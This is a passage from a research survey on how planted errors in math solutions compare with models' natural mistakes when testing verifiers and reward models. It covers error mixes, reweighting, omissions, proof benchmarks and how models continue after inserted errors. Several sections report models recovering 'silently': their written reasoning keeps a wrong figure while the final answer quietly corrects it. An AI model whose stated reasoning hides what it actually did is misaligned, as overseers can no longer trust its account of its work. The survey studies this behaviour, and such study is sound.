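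Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the errors they often found in Llama are common to models of similar size. They wrote a prompt with five checks aimed at eight of their error classes, and it helped two other models as well as Llama. Qwen3-32B's average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems fell from 692 to 443. This is indirect evidence at best, because the researchers did not classify the other models' errors. Two general questions, about logic and about understanding the problem, had already reduced Qwen's total to 474, so most of its improvement didn't depend on the detailed classes.

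Error counts also depend on whether researchers count every wrong step or only the first. In an older study, *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 classify the wrong steps in 2,500 solutions to GSM8K problems and 2,500 to MATH problems, as part of their work on a verifier called *MATH-Minos*. The most common cause in both sets was "accumulation", meaning that an earlier mistake had made the step wrong. Counting every wrong step therefore means that one mistake early in a long solution can add several to the total. After accumulation, calculation and logical errors were about equally common on GSM8K, while logical errors far outnumbered calculation errors on MATH.

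Gao and colleagues told GPT-4 which steps were wrong because, without help, it judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on MATH. But they used Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which are unreliable, so GPT-4 must sometimes have been asked to identify an error in a correct step.

### Arithmetic errors and the size of the numbers

The share of arithmetic errors also depends on the numbers in the problem. Shrestha and colleagues took 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K and replaced their numbers, leaving the method for solving each problem unchanged. They made 5,000 variants at each of six levels. At the lowest level, each new number had as many digits as the old one. At the highest, the new numbers were between 1 million and 10 million, although in multiplications the researchers enlarged only one factor.

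To separate arithmetic errors from logical ones, GPT-4o translated each wrong solution into a short program that followed the same reasoning. If the program gave the right answer when run, the error was in the arithmetic or a miscopied number. Otherwise, the error was logical. A check by hand found that 197 of 200 classifications were right, so these labels are more trustworthy than most labels from a language model. Solutions with both kinds of error count as logical, so the method undercounts arithmetic slips.

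The table gives the percentage of all solutions with each kind of error. The last column is the non-logical share of the errors.

| Model | Logical, lowest → highest level | Non-logical, lowest → highest level | Non-logical share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 → 19.4 | 1.9 → 68.8 | 12% → 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 → 17.3 | 0.5 → 38.6 | 4% → 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 → 9.9 | 0.4 → 16.4 | 7% → 62% |
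| GPT-4o | 5.1 → 5.3 | 0.1 → 5.2 | 2% → 50% |
| o3-mini (100 problems per level) | 5 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 0% → 0% |

When the problems used larger numbers but required the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors went from almost entirely logical to mostly arithmetical. Larger numbers also caused most models to make more logical errors, with the biggest rise, 14 percentage points, in Gemma 2 2B. So even one model working on one set of problems has no single natural mix of errors that planted errors could copy.

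The reasoning model o3-mini made hardly any arithmetic slips at any level. On easy problems with small numbers, such slips may now be too rare to matter for a verifier of recent models. They still occur on hard problems, where the panel in *Reasoning Jury* attributed 476 defects to computation and algebra.

### The mixes that corrupters choose

Researchers who plant errors seldom try to match any of these profiles. In the test by Li, Wang and colleagues, each of the nine error types has an equal share, about 11%. The rules that Wu, Kapur and colleagues wrote for long multiplication produce only arithmetic errors. Of the twelve rules in ROSCOE, four alter numbers or operations, and none is designed to imitate a misreading of the problem.

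Equal shares of each error type are useful for comparing types, but they are a poor guide to average performance. Excluding cases where the model was right, Yoshida's team used 20 classes and 619 labels, so equal shares would give each class 5%. Misapplied theorems, which make up 12.4% of the natural errors, would be underrepresented by a factor of two and a half. Mistakes about the size or order of numbers, which have only four labels, would be nearly eight times too common.

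Sun and colleagues object more broadly that errors inserted into correct solutions may not reflect how models fail naturally. If the inserted errors have the wrong mix of types, that is easier to address than other differences from natural errors.

### What reweighting can fix

Suppose that type k makes up a share pₖ of natural errors and qₖ of planted ones. Giving each planted error of that type a weight of pₖ / qₖ makes the planted set match the natural mix. If a verifier catches a fraction aₖ of the planted errors of type k, its reweighted catch rate is

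Σ pₖaₖ

If it catches a fraction bₖ of the natural errors of the same type, its true catch rate is Σ pₖbₖ. Reweighting therefore leaves an error of

Σ pₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

Suppose a test contains 90% planted arithmetic slips and 10% planted misreadings, and a verifier catches 95% of the slips and 40% of the misreadings. Its raw score is 89.5%. If a solver's natural errors are 30% slips and 70% misreadings, reweighting to match that mix lowers the score to 56.5%, which is a useful correction. But if the verifier catches only 80% of the natural slips and 30% of the natural misreadings, its true catch rate is 45%. Reweighting by type can't reveal this remaining gap, because it uses only the catch rates for planted errors.

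Reweighting also needs some planted errors of every type, because a type with qₖ = 0 can't be given more weight. And it needs reliable values of pₖ. For misunderstood problems, pₖ was 3.3% and 28.6% in the studies of AIME 2026, so the right weight is uncertain by a factor of almost nine.

A designer can get the same effect by planting errors in realistic proportions from the start, as Pan and colleagues did. For each question, they estimated how often each type of mistake occurred, drew a type at random in those proportions, and had GPT-4o write a wrong solution of that type. This is better than using one overall mix because it avoids planting, say, a counting error in a problem with nothing to count. They combined these planted errors with natural ones from Llama 3 8B and trained models on both to notice and correct mistakes.

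A Llama 3 8B model trained on the combined set solved 38.3% of MATH problems, while one trained on a similar number of examples containing only its own errors solved 32.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to the greater variety of mistakes. The comparison shows that the planted errors were useful, but it can't show that matching the natural mix helped, because the team didn't train a model on equal shares of each type. Greater variety is hard to get from the solver itself by simple means. When the team made Llama's output more random, the model produced nonsensical errors that it did not make under normal settings.

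Planted errors can be implausible even when there are the right number of each type. The slip in Ana's solution, 4 × 2 = 6, and a wrong digit in the product of two seven-digit numbers are both calculation errors, but solvers make the second kind far more often. K2-Horizon-7B misread 17017 as 107017, and it solved another problem for N = 1,000 when the given value was 10,000. A corrupter told to misread a number could replace 17017 with 250. That error would get the same label, but a verifier would probably notice it more easily.

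Whether a model gets a sum right also depends on the surrounding text, not only on the numbers. Shrestha and colleagues collected the sums that models had got wrong in word problems and gave the same models each sum on its own. The models did significantly better, and the researchers suggest that models learn arithmetic mostly from isolated sums. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the test included only sums that a model had already got wrong, and any change of wording might correct a few.

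One response is to use narrower types, such as miscalculations with numbers above a million. Each type then has fewer examples, and its natural frequency is harder to estimate. Taken to the limit, every planted step is its own type. In the notation used earlier for the corrupter C and the solver M, the weight of a planted step s′ₜ becomes

M(s′ₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / C(s′ₜ | sₜ, x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The numerator is the probability that the solver would write this wrong step itself, which anyone can calculate for a model with open weights. The denominator is the probability that the corrupter would write it, which can be calculated if the corrupter is also an open model or a rule with known odds. This weighting would account for how plausible each error is as well as its type. But if the solver would almost never write most of the planted steps, nearly all the weight would go to a few examples,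 and a set of thousands could be no more informative than a few dozen. Weighting also would not change the steps before the error, which the solver did not write.

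## Omissions, unjustified leaps and misread problems

Reweighting can't help with a mistake that the corrupter never produces. Many corrupters change one step of a correct solution and keep its plan. This step-local corruption tends not to produce misread problems, omissions or unjustified leaps. An unjustified leap is a step whose conclusion, true or false, isn't supported by what came before.

### A price read backwards

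If a solver misreads "3 for $2" as "2 for $3" in Ana's problem, the solution can still be internally consistent. The $18 bill and the $2 change add up to $20, and $18 for 12 pens is $1.50 each, which matches $3 a pair. A checker can find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the problem statement.

Changing only step 1 doesn't produce this, even if the corrupter recomputes the later steps. If it leaves those steps unchanged, step 2 still reads 4 × 2 = 8, but nothing before it gives the 4.

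In the earlier notation, a solver M that misreads the problem x draws every step from

M( · | x̃, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ )

where x̃ is the problem as misread. The result may be a perfect solution to x̃. To imitate it from a correct solution to x, a corrupter has to change several steps in a coordinated way. A verifier that has seen only uncoordinated changes could learn to look for lines that disagree with each other, and a misreading may contain none.

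### A lost solution

Suppose the problem is to find every real number x with x² = 4x.

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² − 4x = 0 | Divide both sides of x² = 4x by x |
| 2 | x(x − 4) = 0 | x = 4 |
| 3 | x = 0 or x = 4 | Check: 4² = 16 = 4 × 4 |

The second solution loses x = 0 because the solver divides by x, which is valid only if x isn't zero, and never considers the case where it is. The value 4 does solve the equation, and the check is right. The solution is missing a line such as "if x = 0, both sides are 0, so 0 is also a solution".

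A PRM scores only the lines that were written, so someone labeling this solution has to mark a line next to the omission as the error. One annotator might mark the division because it needs x to be nonzero. Another might accept the division as a way of finding one solution and mark the last line, where the solver stops too soon. The same three lines would be correct if the problem had asked only for positive solutions.

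A corrupter could cut "x = 0 or" from step 3 of the correct solution, but step 2 would still show the factor x, so a verifier could see at once that x = 0 was missing. The natural version has no step that hints at x = 0.

### A pattern that stops

For n = 1, 2 and 3, the formula n² + n + 41 gives 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. A solver who concludes that it gives a prime for every positive whole number has made an unjustified leap. More examples would make the leap more tempting, because the formula gives primes for every whole number from n = 0 to n = 39. At n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41².

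The same kind of leap can end in a true statement. A solver might conclude from 43, 47 and 53 that n² + n + 41 is always odd. This is true, because n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, but the three examples don't prove it. A verifier that checked only whether each conclusion was true would reject the claim about primes and accept the claim about odd numbers, although the reasoning is equally bad in both.

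Altering one step of a correct solution is unlikely to produce either leap. A correct answer to "Is n² + n + 41 always prime?" gives a counterexample such as n = 40, where the value is 1681 = 41². Altering a step of that answer gives a mistake about 1681, not a generalization from small cases. The filters described earlier would also usually discard a leap to a true conclusion, because they keep a planted error only if the final answer is wrong or every completion from the altered step fails.

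### How often they occur in proofs

The first large studies of model-written olympiad proofs found many such mistakes. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had four experts grade proofs by 11 models for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and record the first failure in each proof. The most common type was faulty logic, which included unjustified leaps. o3-mini often called crucial steps "trivial", and models frequently assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue. Most models handled algebra and arithmetic well.

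Language models that graded the same proofs often gave credit for unjustified reasoning. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points out of 42. Given a marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5.

For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues had seven evaluators study five models' attempts at 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their six classes of fallacy include "proof by example", where a solver draws a general conclusion from a few cases, and "proposal without verification", where a solver suggests a method but gives no argument that it works. Proposal without verification was the second most common class, after invented facts. Correct final answers did not indicate sound reasoning. On problems with a final answer, DeepSeek got it right 63.2% of the time, but none of the solutions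 with correct answers was fully correct.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, automated the same comparison for 200 olympiad-level inequalities. They built separate judges to detect generalization from toy cases, logical gaps, careless approximations and calculation errors. Models' accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when their solutions had to pass all four judges as well as reach the right answer. Some of that fall comes from the numerical judges, and the calculation-error judge was the least reliable of the four, with an accuracy of 0.71 on hand-labeled solutions.

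Newer models write much better proofs, but counts from two 2026 studies show that they still make the same kinds of mistake. In *ComBench*, ten models made four attempts at each of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, and 2,945 of the 4,000 attempts fell short of full marks. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of two models on 245 undergraduate and doctoral proof problems. A dash means that the study has no separate class for that kind of mistake.

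| Main fault | ComBench, ten models | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea missing | 41.2% | – | – |
| Wrong target (ComBench) or misread problem | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Misjudging whether the statement is true | – | 28.7% | 20.3% |
| Unjustified leap | 4.9% | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| Missing case or incomplete argument | 3.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Calculation | – | 1.1% | 6.2% |
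| Number of failed proofs | 2,945 | 94 | 177 |

Calculation errors account for just one of GPT-5.5's 94 failures. A corrupter that only altered numbers would imitate almost none of them.

ComBench's 20.0% for "wrong target" includes proofs with the wrong final value as well as misread problems. Its 4.9% for unjustified leaps probably understates their frequency, because ComBench labels each proof with only one main fault, and a solver without the central idea may well fill the gap with an unsupported claim. An automatic verifier decided which proofs had failed in the AdvancedMathBench columns. It rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs in a held-out set with expert labels, so some of the "failures" may be sound.

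The two AdvancedMathBench models attempted the same problems. The stronger one made far fewer unjustified leaps than the weaker one (13 compared with 41) but misread slightly more problems (14 compared with 12). Misreadings make up a larger share of its failures because it made fewer mistakes of other kinds. One example of a misreading in this taxonomy is replacing the condition |x| > M with x > M, which drops all the large negative numbers.

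One of GPT-5.5's proofs in ComBench makes an unjustified leap to a true conclusion. The problem asks for the smallest possible number of increasing paths on a numbered n × n board. GPT-5.5 proved a lower bound and then needed to show that some board has exactly that many paths. To do this, it had to remove some cells, no two of them adjacent, so that the rest formed a tree (a connected network with no loops). It stated that "the standard zig-zag deletion pattern" does this, but never described the pattern. The final formula is correct, and the proof earned 6 points out of 7. When the benchmark also asked for an actual board, GPT-5.5 did not supply an acceptable one.

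Research-level problems give models more chances to misread. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) gave four models 34 tasks from published papers. Each model had to prove that a route-planning algorithm always stays within some multiple of the best possible route, and to work out that multiple. The proofs contained 160 unsupported inferences, compared with 24 missed edge cases and 17 inequalities pointing the wrong way. Misunderstandings of the problem tended to come early and spoil the reasoning that followed.

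Telling the models the right multiple reduced cases of reasoning about an irrelevant or narrower problem from 56 to 19, but unsupported inferences rose slightly, from 160 to 166. Knowing the multiple evidently helps a model stay on the right problem but doesn't help it justify its inferences.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for three questions from mathematicians' own research. Every proof relied on at least one important claim without a proof or citation. Eight proofs from one model can't establish a rate, but their attempt to detect these claims is useful. They searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", then had a language model judge whether each claim needed support. All five claims that the judge confirmed were real faults, but the method caught only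 four of the eight proofs. The other four applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions failed, and used no such phrase. A verifier trained only on planted leaps introduced with "clearly" would therefore see no examples of unmarked leaps, which are harder to detect.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

Long proofs often contain several errors, some more serious than others. The part of AdvancedMathBench that tests verifiers contains 888 model-written proofs, and Kong and colleagues had experts sort the errors in them into two groups. A fatal error breaks the main line of reasoning or prevents the proof from reaching its conclusion, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence. A recoverable error is a local fault that a small correction or short justification would fix. The experts recorded the first fatal error in each proof and any recoverable errors before it.

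They don't stop at the first error because models often make a minor mistake before the one that invalidates the proof. One proof is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions for curvature, which is recoverable. The fatal error is in step 9, which concludes that the circle is shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The proof has shown only that such a curve, if there is one, must be a circle.

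The gap matters because the same pattern of argument can lead to a false conclusion. If N is the largest positive whole number, then N² can't be larger than N, so N must be 1. This follows from the assumption, but there is no largest whole number. In the curve proof, the conclusion is true, but an argument is missing. A first-error label would go to step 5, and the PRM training objective described earlier would then leave out step 9.

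Flipping a sign in a proof may produce only a recoverable error. To plant a fatal error, someone has to damage something that the conclusion depends on.

The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of error but counts a proof as correct only if it has neither, even though a recoverable error need not invalidate a proof. Small omitted justifications count as recoverable errors, while omissions that are conventional in mathematical writing don't count as errors. The label of a whole proof can therefore depend on whether one small omission is conventional.

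Verifiers have trouble with the same boundary. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases Kong and colleagues judged that it had been too strict. It rejected one sound argument about stability for using a standard approximation without writing out the routine derivation. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs:

| Fault in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
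|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| Calculation | 15 | 32 |
| Anything else | 21 | 41 |
| Total | 112 | 251 |

Leaps, incomplete arguments and misreadings make up about 70% of the flawed proofs that each verifier accepted. This is their share of the misses, not the rate at which the verifiers miss them, which would also depend on how many proofs of each type the test contains. GPT-5.5 rejected some proofs over harmless omissions and accepted others with serious gaps, so making it uniformly more or less strict would fix one fault but worsen the other.

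### Planting them anyway

Defenders of planted errors can reply that these limits come from changing only one step, rather than from planting errors in general. Someone planting errors can also delete part of a solution or start from a different problem. The errors planted in Trojan-Bench already include many logical gaps, and PRMBench, another test built from planted errors, has a class for missing prerequisites.

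Deleting a justification is the simplest method. *Mind the Gap* (2025) removes intermediate steps from complete solutions and keeps them as labels, so a model can learn where steps are missing and what they should be. It leaves one solution in five intact so the model learns that sometimes nothing is missing. Because the original solutions are correct, the line after each gap is still true, so this kind of deletion doesn't produce leaps to false conclusions, such as the claim about primes.

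Deleting a case can produce a false conclusion. Suppose a correct solution to x² = 4x first notes that x = 0 works and then divides by x for all other values. If the corrupter removes the first case, the words "for all other values" and the 0 in the final answer, the solution now makes the natural mistake of dividing by x and losing x = 0. Deleting a case from a solution that factors the equation would not produce this mistake. A corrupter with several correct solutions to choose from can therefore imitate more omissions.

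To plant a misreading in Ana's problem, the corrupter can change the price to "2 for $3", have a model solve the altered problem correctly, and attach the solution to the original statement. This reproduces the misreading exactly, because it draws every step from M given x̃. The steps are consistent with one another and in the solver's own style, and only the misreading is artificial.

The method can also create an omission. The answer x = 4 is correct for "find the positive solutions of x² = 4x", but it leaves out x = 0 when the problem is to find all solutions.

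An alteration to the problem has to change which solutions are correct, since a solution to the altered problem may also solve the original. Comparing the final answers to the two problems catches many alterations that fail this test, but for a proof someone has to read the argument. The alteration should also be a misreading that a solver might plausibly make. Swapping the 3 and the 2 is more believable than replacing the 3 with 17, and a list of natural misreadings would be a good source of alterations.

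The first error is not always easy to locate either. In the misread pens problem, it is step 1. Llama-3.3-70B got the egg problem wrong by ignoring the "at least 200" condition, but a solver who does this can still correctly show that the number of eggs is one more than a multiple of 156, so the first wrong step is choosing 157. Someone has to find that step, which brings back some of the labeling work that planting errors was supposed to avoid.

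| Method | Misread problem | Omission | Unjustified leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one step | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, usually to a false conclusion |
| Delete a justification | No | Yes | Yes, to a true conclusion |
| Delete a case | No | Yes | Yes, if the conclusion still claims to cover every case |
| Solve an altered problem | Yes | Yes, if the alteration removes a case | Rarely |

A language model with the right instructions can write other leaps, including generalizations from small cases. The largest class of errors in ComBench is harder to imitate. ComBench describes a solver who makes some local observations but never finds the idea that would control the whole problem. A corrupter can delete the central idea from a correct proof, but the remaining steps still lead up to that idea and then use it, while the solver's attempt never had a correct plan. The obvious way to get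 such an attempt is to let a model try the problem and fail, but then the error is natural, not planted.

### Gaps that a reader can fill

Deleting a line doesn't always make a proof wrong. Consider this proof that n² + n + 41 is odd:

1. n² + n = n(n + 1).
2. One of n and n + 1 is even, so their product is even.
3. Adding 41 to an even number gives an odd number.

Without step 2, the proof goes straight from n(n + 1) to the claim that adding 41 gives an odd number. Most mathematicians would fill the gap without noticing it, while a teacher marking a first course on proofs might take off a point. A corrupter that labels every deletion as an error applies the teacher's stricter standard.

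Huang and Yang (2025) built a verifier for olympiad proofs in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* and concluded that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because a reader could take one for concise writing. The verifier in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research in theoretical computer science, tolerates phrases like "the rest follows by simple algebra" but rejects critical gaps.

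Some grading instructions try to specify more exactly which omissions count as errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats a missing justification as a gap only if closing it would take a substantive new argument. If the claim is correct and obvious to an expert, leaving out the reason is acceptable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs a verifier to flag a suspicious step only if the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not supply the missing justification by standard methods.

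This test separates the examples well:

| What is missing | Does the proof depend on it? | Could a reader supply it? | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One of n and n + 1 is even" | Yes | Yes, at once | No |
| The case x = 0 in x² = 4x | Yes | No, because the stated answer is incomplete | Yes |
| A proof that a shortest curve exists | Yes | Only with a substantial argument | Yes |
| A proof that n² + n + 41 is always prime | Yes | No, because the claim is false | Yes |

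All four are missing pieces that the conclusion needs. A program that deletes lines can record where each gap is, but it can't determine from the deletion alone which gaps are errors.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from solutions to grade-school problems and asked four open models, with between 2 and 26 billion parameters, whether the answer followed. The models accepted between 78% and 98.7% of the damaged solutions. Madiraju calls this defensible when a reader can infer the missing step, so the high rates don't necessarily show a serious failure to notice omissions. For example, if the line 4 × 2 = 8 is deleted from Ana's solution, it is still reasonable to say that $12 follows.

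The largest model flagged 29.3% of solutions that contained an invented supporting fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones, so it wasn't simply approving everything. For the smaller models, the experiment can't show whether they tolerate harmless gaps or just answer "valid" out of habit. Madiraju notes that testing solutions with known errors, such as bad arithmetic, would help distinguish the two.

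Some gaps are also much easier to fill than others. In another test, Madiraju deleted an intermediate value from a chain of reasoning. The smallest model still reached the right answer 41.6% of the time when the deletion came early and 97.9% when it came late. Deleting steps at random will therefore create both serious and trivial gaps, and labeling them all as errors could train a verifier to be too strict, as GPT-5.5-xhigh was.

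Asking a model to fill a gap in a proof instead of judging it avoids the need to decide whether the gap counts as an error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) removes marked passages from 200 correct proofs, two-thirds of the average proof, and gives full credit for anything that completes the argument. But this measures how well a model fills marked gaps, while a verifier has to find gaps that aren't marked.

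Trying to fill gaps can also help filter planted omissions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a verifier expand each step into a more detailed derivation of the same conclusion and treats failure as a sign of a possible gap. A corrupter could apply the same test to its deletions and keep only those that a model fails to repair. The labels would then depend on the repairing model. A weak model would leave trivial gaps in the dataset because it couldn't repair them, while a strong one might prove a missing lemma that the solver could never have proved, which would remove a serious omission from the dataset.

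ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use different rules for missing justifications, and anyone who plants errors by deleting lines has to choose a rule too.

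## What happens after the first mistake

Anyone who plants an error in a solution also has to decide how the solution continues after it. That choice determines which clues a verifier gets, and those clues may differ from the ones that follow a solver's own mistake.

### Four ways to continue from 4 × 2 = 6

Suppose a corrupter has put the slip 4 × 2 = 6 into Ana's solution.

| What happens next | Next line | What a verifier could notice |
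|---|---|---|
| The old steps stay | 20 − 8 = 12 | The 8 contradicts the 6 |
| The solution stops | None | There is no answer, and the last line is always the wrong one |
| The corrupter recomputes the later steps | 20 − 6 = 14 | The false product and the wrong answer |
| A model continues freely | 20 − 6 = 14, 20 − 8 = 12, or "Wait, 4 × 2 is 8" | It depends on the model |

Keeping the original steps after the error, as ROSCOE's rules do, makes the error easiest to catch, because a verifier can see the mismatch without doing any multiplication. But it can also mislead the verifier about where the error is, since the 8 in step 3 now has no source and step 3 may look like the faulty one.

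Ending a solution at its first mistake removes the contradiction. But if all the correct solutions in the training data run to the end, a verifier could learn to reject the last line of any unfinished solution. Cutting the correct solutions at the same point would remove that clue.

Recomputing most closely resembles a natural slip. The only false calculation is the multiplication, and the $14 at the end helps only a verifier that can solve the problem itself.

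The choice makes no difference to a PRM that scores each step using only the text up to that point and trains only on labels up to the first error, because all four versions give it the same training signal. The continuation matters for critics, which usually read the whole solution, and for any verifier that has to label the later steps.

### Valid steps on a false premise

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of error. An accumulation error is carried over from an earlier mistake, as when 20 − 6 = 14 is correct arithmetic but uses a wrong number. A native error is a new mistake, such as 4 × 2 = 6.

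The method separates new mistakes from accumulation errors by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier statements needed to check it. In Ana's solution, the premises of step 3 are the result of step 2 and the $20 in the problem. A language model first lists the premises of every step. It then checks each step's calculation on its own and its logic against only those premises. A program then follows the links and labels a step an accumulation error if it passed both checks but has a wrong premise. Any step that relies on that one gets the same label.

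If the solution later included the line "12 pens make a dozen," that line would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on step 2. But a dataset that marks everything after the first error as incorrect would mark this line incorrect too.

The researchers tested this on 607 solutions to problems from four collections. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the labels. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with 5 of the error labels. The solutions contain 764 native errors and 741 accumulation errors, so nearly half of the wrong steps were wrong only because they built on an earlier mistake. The table shows how often two models labeled steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with natural mistakes.

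| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | Everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The models' low scores on accumulation errors may include steps they called native errors, because that answer counted as a failure, just as accepting the step did. Premise links help partly because the program, not the model, assigns the accumulation label. But the links also make models reject more good steps. With them, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 98.6% to 91.8%.

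Mukherjee and colleagues report results for natural and planted errors separately. Llama 3.1 8B produced the 214 solutions with natural errors. GPT-4o made another 190 by planting errors in correct solutions and revising the later steps to match. Even with those revisions, the planted solutions were easier to label in all 56 comparisons (seven models, four collections, with and without premise links), by 1.9 to 25.4 percentage points. For example, GPT-4o, given everything up to the step it was judging, labeled 75.3% of steps correctly in planted GSM8K solutions and 53.8% in natural ones.

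The researchers conclude that planted errors can make models look better at finding real errors than they are. That is probably right, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the scores are averages over steps. At the rates in the table, if every step after the error depends on it, GPT-4o would label about 28% of the steps in an eight-step solution correctly if the error came at step 2 and about 79% if it came at step 7. If GPT-4o tended to plant errors later than Llama made them, models would score higher on the planted solutions even if the errors were equally hard to spot. The planted errors are also in problems that Llama had solved, which were probably easier on average.

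### What models did with inserted errors in 2024

Letting a model continue from a planted error shows whether it recovers from the error. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tried this with three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. For each model, they sampled 300 correct solutions from each of four sets of word problems. They changed a number in each solution, usually by 1, 2 or 3. Then they deleted everything after that number and had the same model finish the solution. They kept only changes that would make the final answer wrong if the model carried them forward, so a right answer meant the model had recovered.

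Three annotators then classified each recovery as "faithful" or "unfaithful", the paper's terms for open and silent corrections. In a faithful recovery, the model might write "4 × 2 = 6. Sorry, that should be 8", or simply redo the calculation. In an unfaithful one, it might write 4 × 2 = 6 and go straight to 20 − 8 = 12 without explaining the 8.

The first experiment compared small errors with large ones. The researchers raised the same number by either 1 or 101. These are the results for GSM8K:

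| Model | Error | Recovered openly | Recovered silently | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 81.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 2.7% | 65.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 1.8% | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 2.6% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 7.0% | 72.3% | 20.7% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, but only GPT-4 usually acknowledged the error when it recovered. The text a verifier receives therefore differs greatly depending on which model continues the solution freely. When a model recovers without saying so, the solution contains the same contradiction as when a corrupter leaves the old steps in place, except that the model produced it.

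In a second experiment, the researchers replaced ten non-digit characters in the text before the error. Claude's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, nearly all of it silent. Asking Claude to watch for mistakes had a smaller effect on the total recovery rate, but raised open recoveries from 3.2% to 15.9%.

The third experiment, with GPT-4 only, varied where the error appeared. A copying error changes a number that the text has already given correctly. A calculation error changes a newly calculated number. A propagated calculation error changes that number and its next appearance, so the mistake seems to have been confirmed. GPT-4 was much less likely to recover when a later line repeated the wrong number. On GSM8K, it recovered from 95.0% of the copying errors, 78.6% of the calculation errors and 26.5% of the propagated ones. The order was the same on the other three sets of problems.

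Yee and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 makes such errors when none are planted. They labeled 200 of its flawed solutions by hand. After they removed correct but badly formatted answers and solutions to bad questions, 74 natural wrong solutions remained. In 7 of these, GPT-4 had introduced a calculation error and carried it forward, as in the experiment. In another 6, it tried to skip intermediate steps, which resembles silent recovery.

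The researchers call this preliminary evidence that errors and recoveries like those in their experiment occur naturally. But only 7 of the 74 cases (9.5%) involved such errors, close to the share of plain miscalculations that Yoshida and colleagues later found in Llama-3.3-70B's work. The other 67 went wrong in some other way, and the recovery rate for changed numbers may be a poor guide to recovery from misreadings or bad logic. The check also gives no figure for how often GPT-4 recovered from its own mistakes.

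### What reasoning models do

Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, so they have more room to notice a mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted a calculation error at the start of that draft. They instructed GPT-5 to write the opening as if thinking aloud, make an arithmetic mistake as early as was plausible, and stop there. The tested model then continued the draft and wrote its answer.

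In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept this error throughout its draft and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its answer, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

Three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did this in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and corrected the error within the draft in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered within the draft in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and in 81.9% of a set of harder problems from MATH.

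Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally without putting it into words. A simpler explanation is that they ignore the draft and solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its answer. The 32-billion-parameter model still recovered in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% when the question was visible. But it could still have solved the problem again, because the draft repeats the facts it needs. In the duck example, the draft gives the numbers of eggs laid, eaten and baked.

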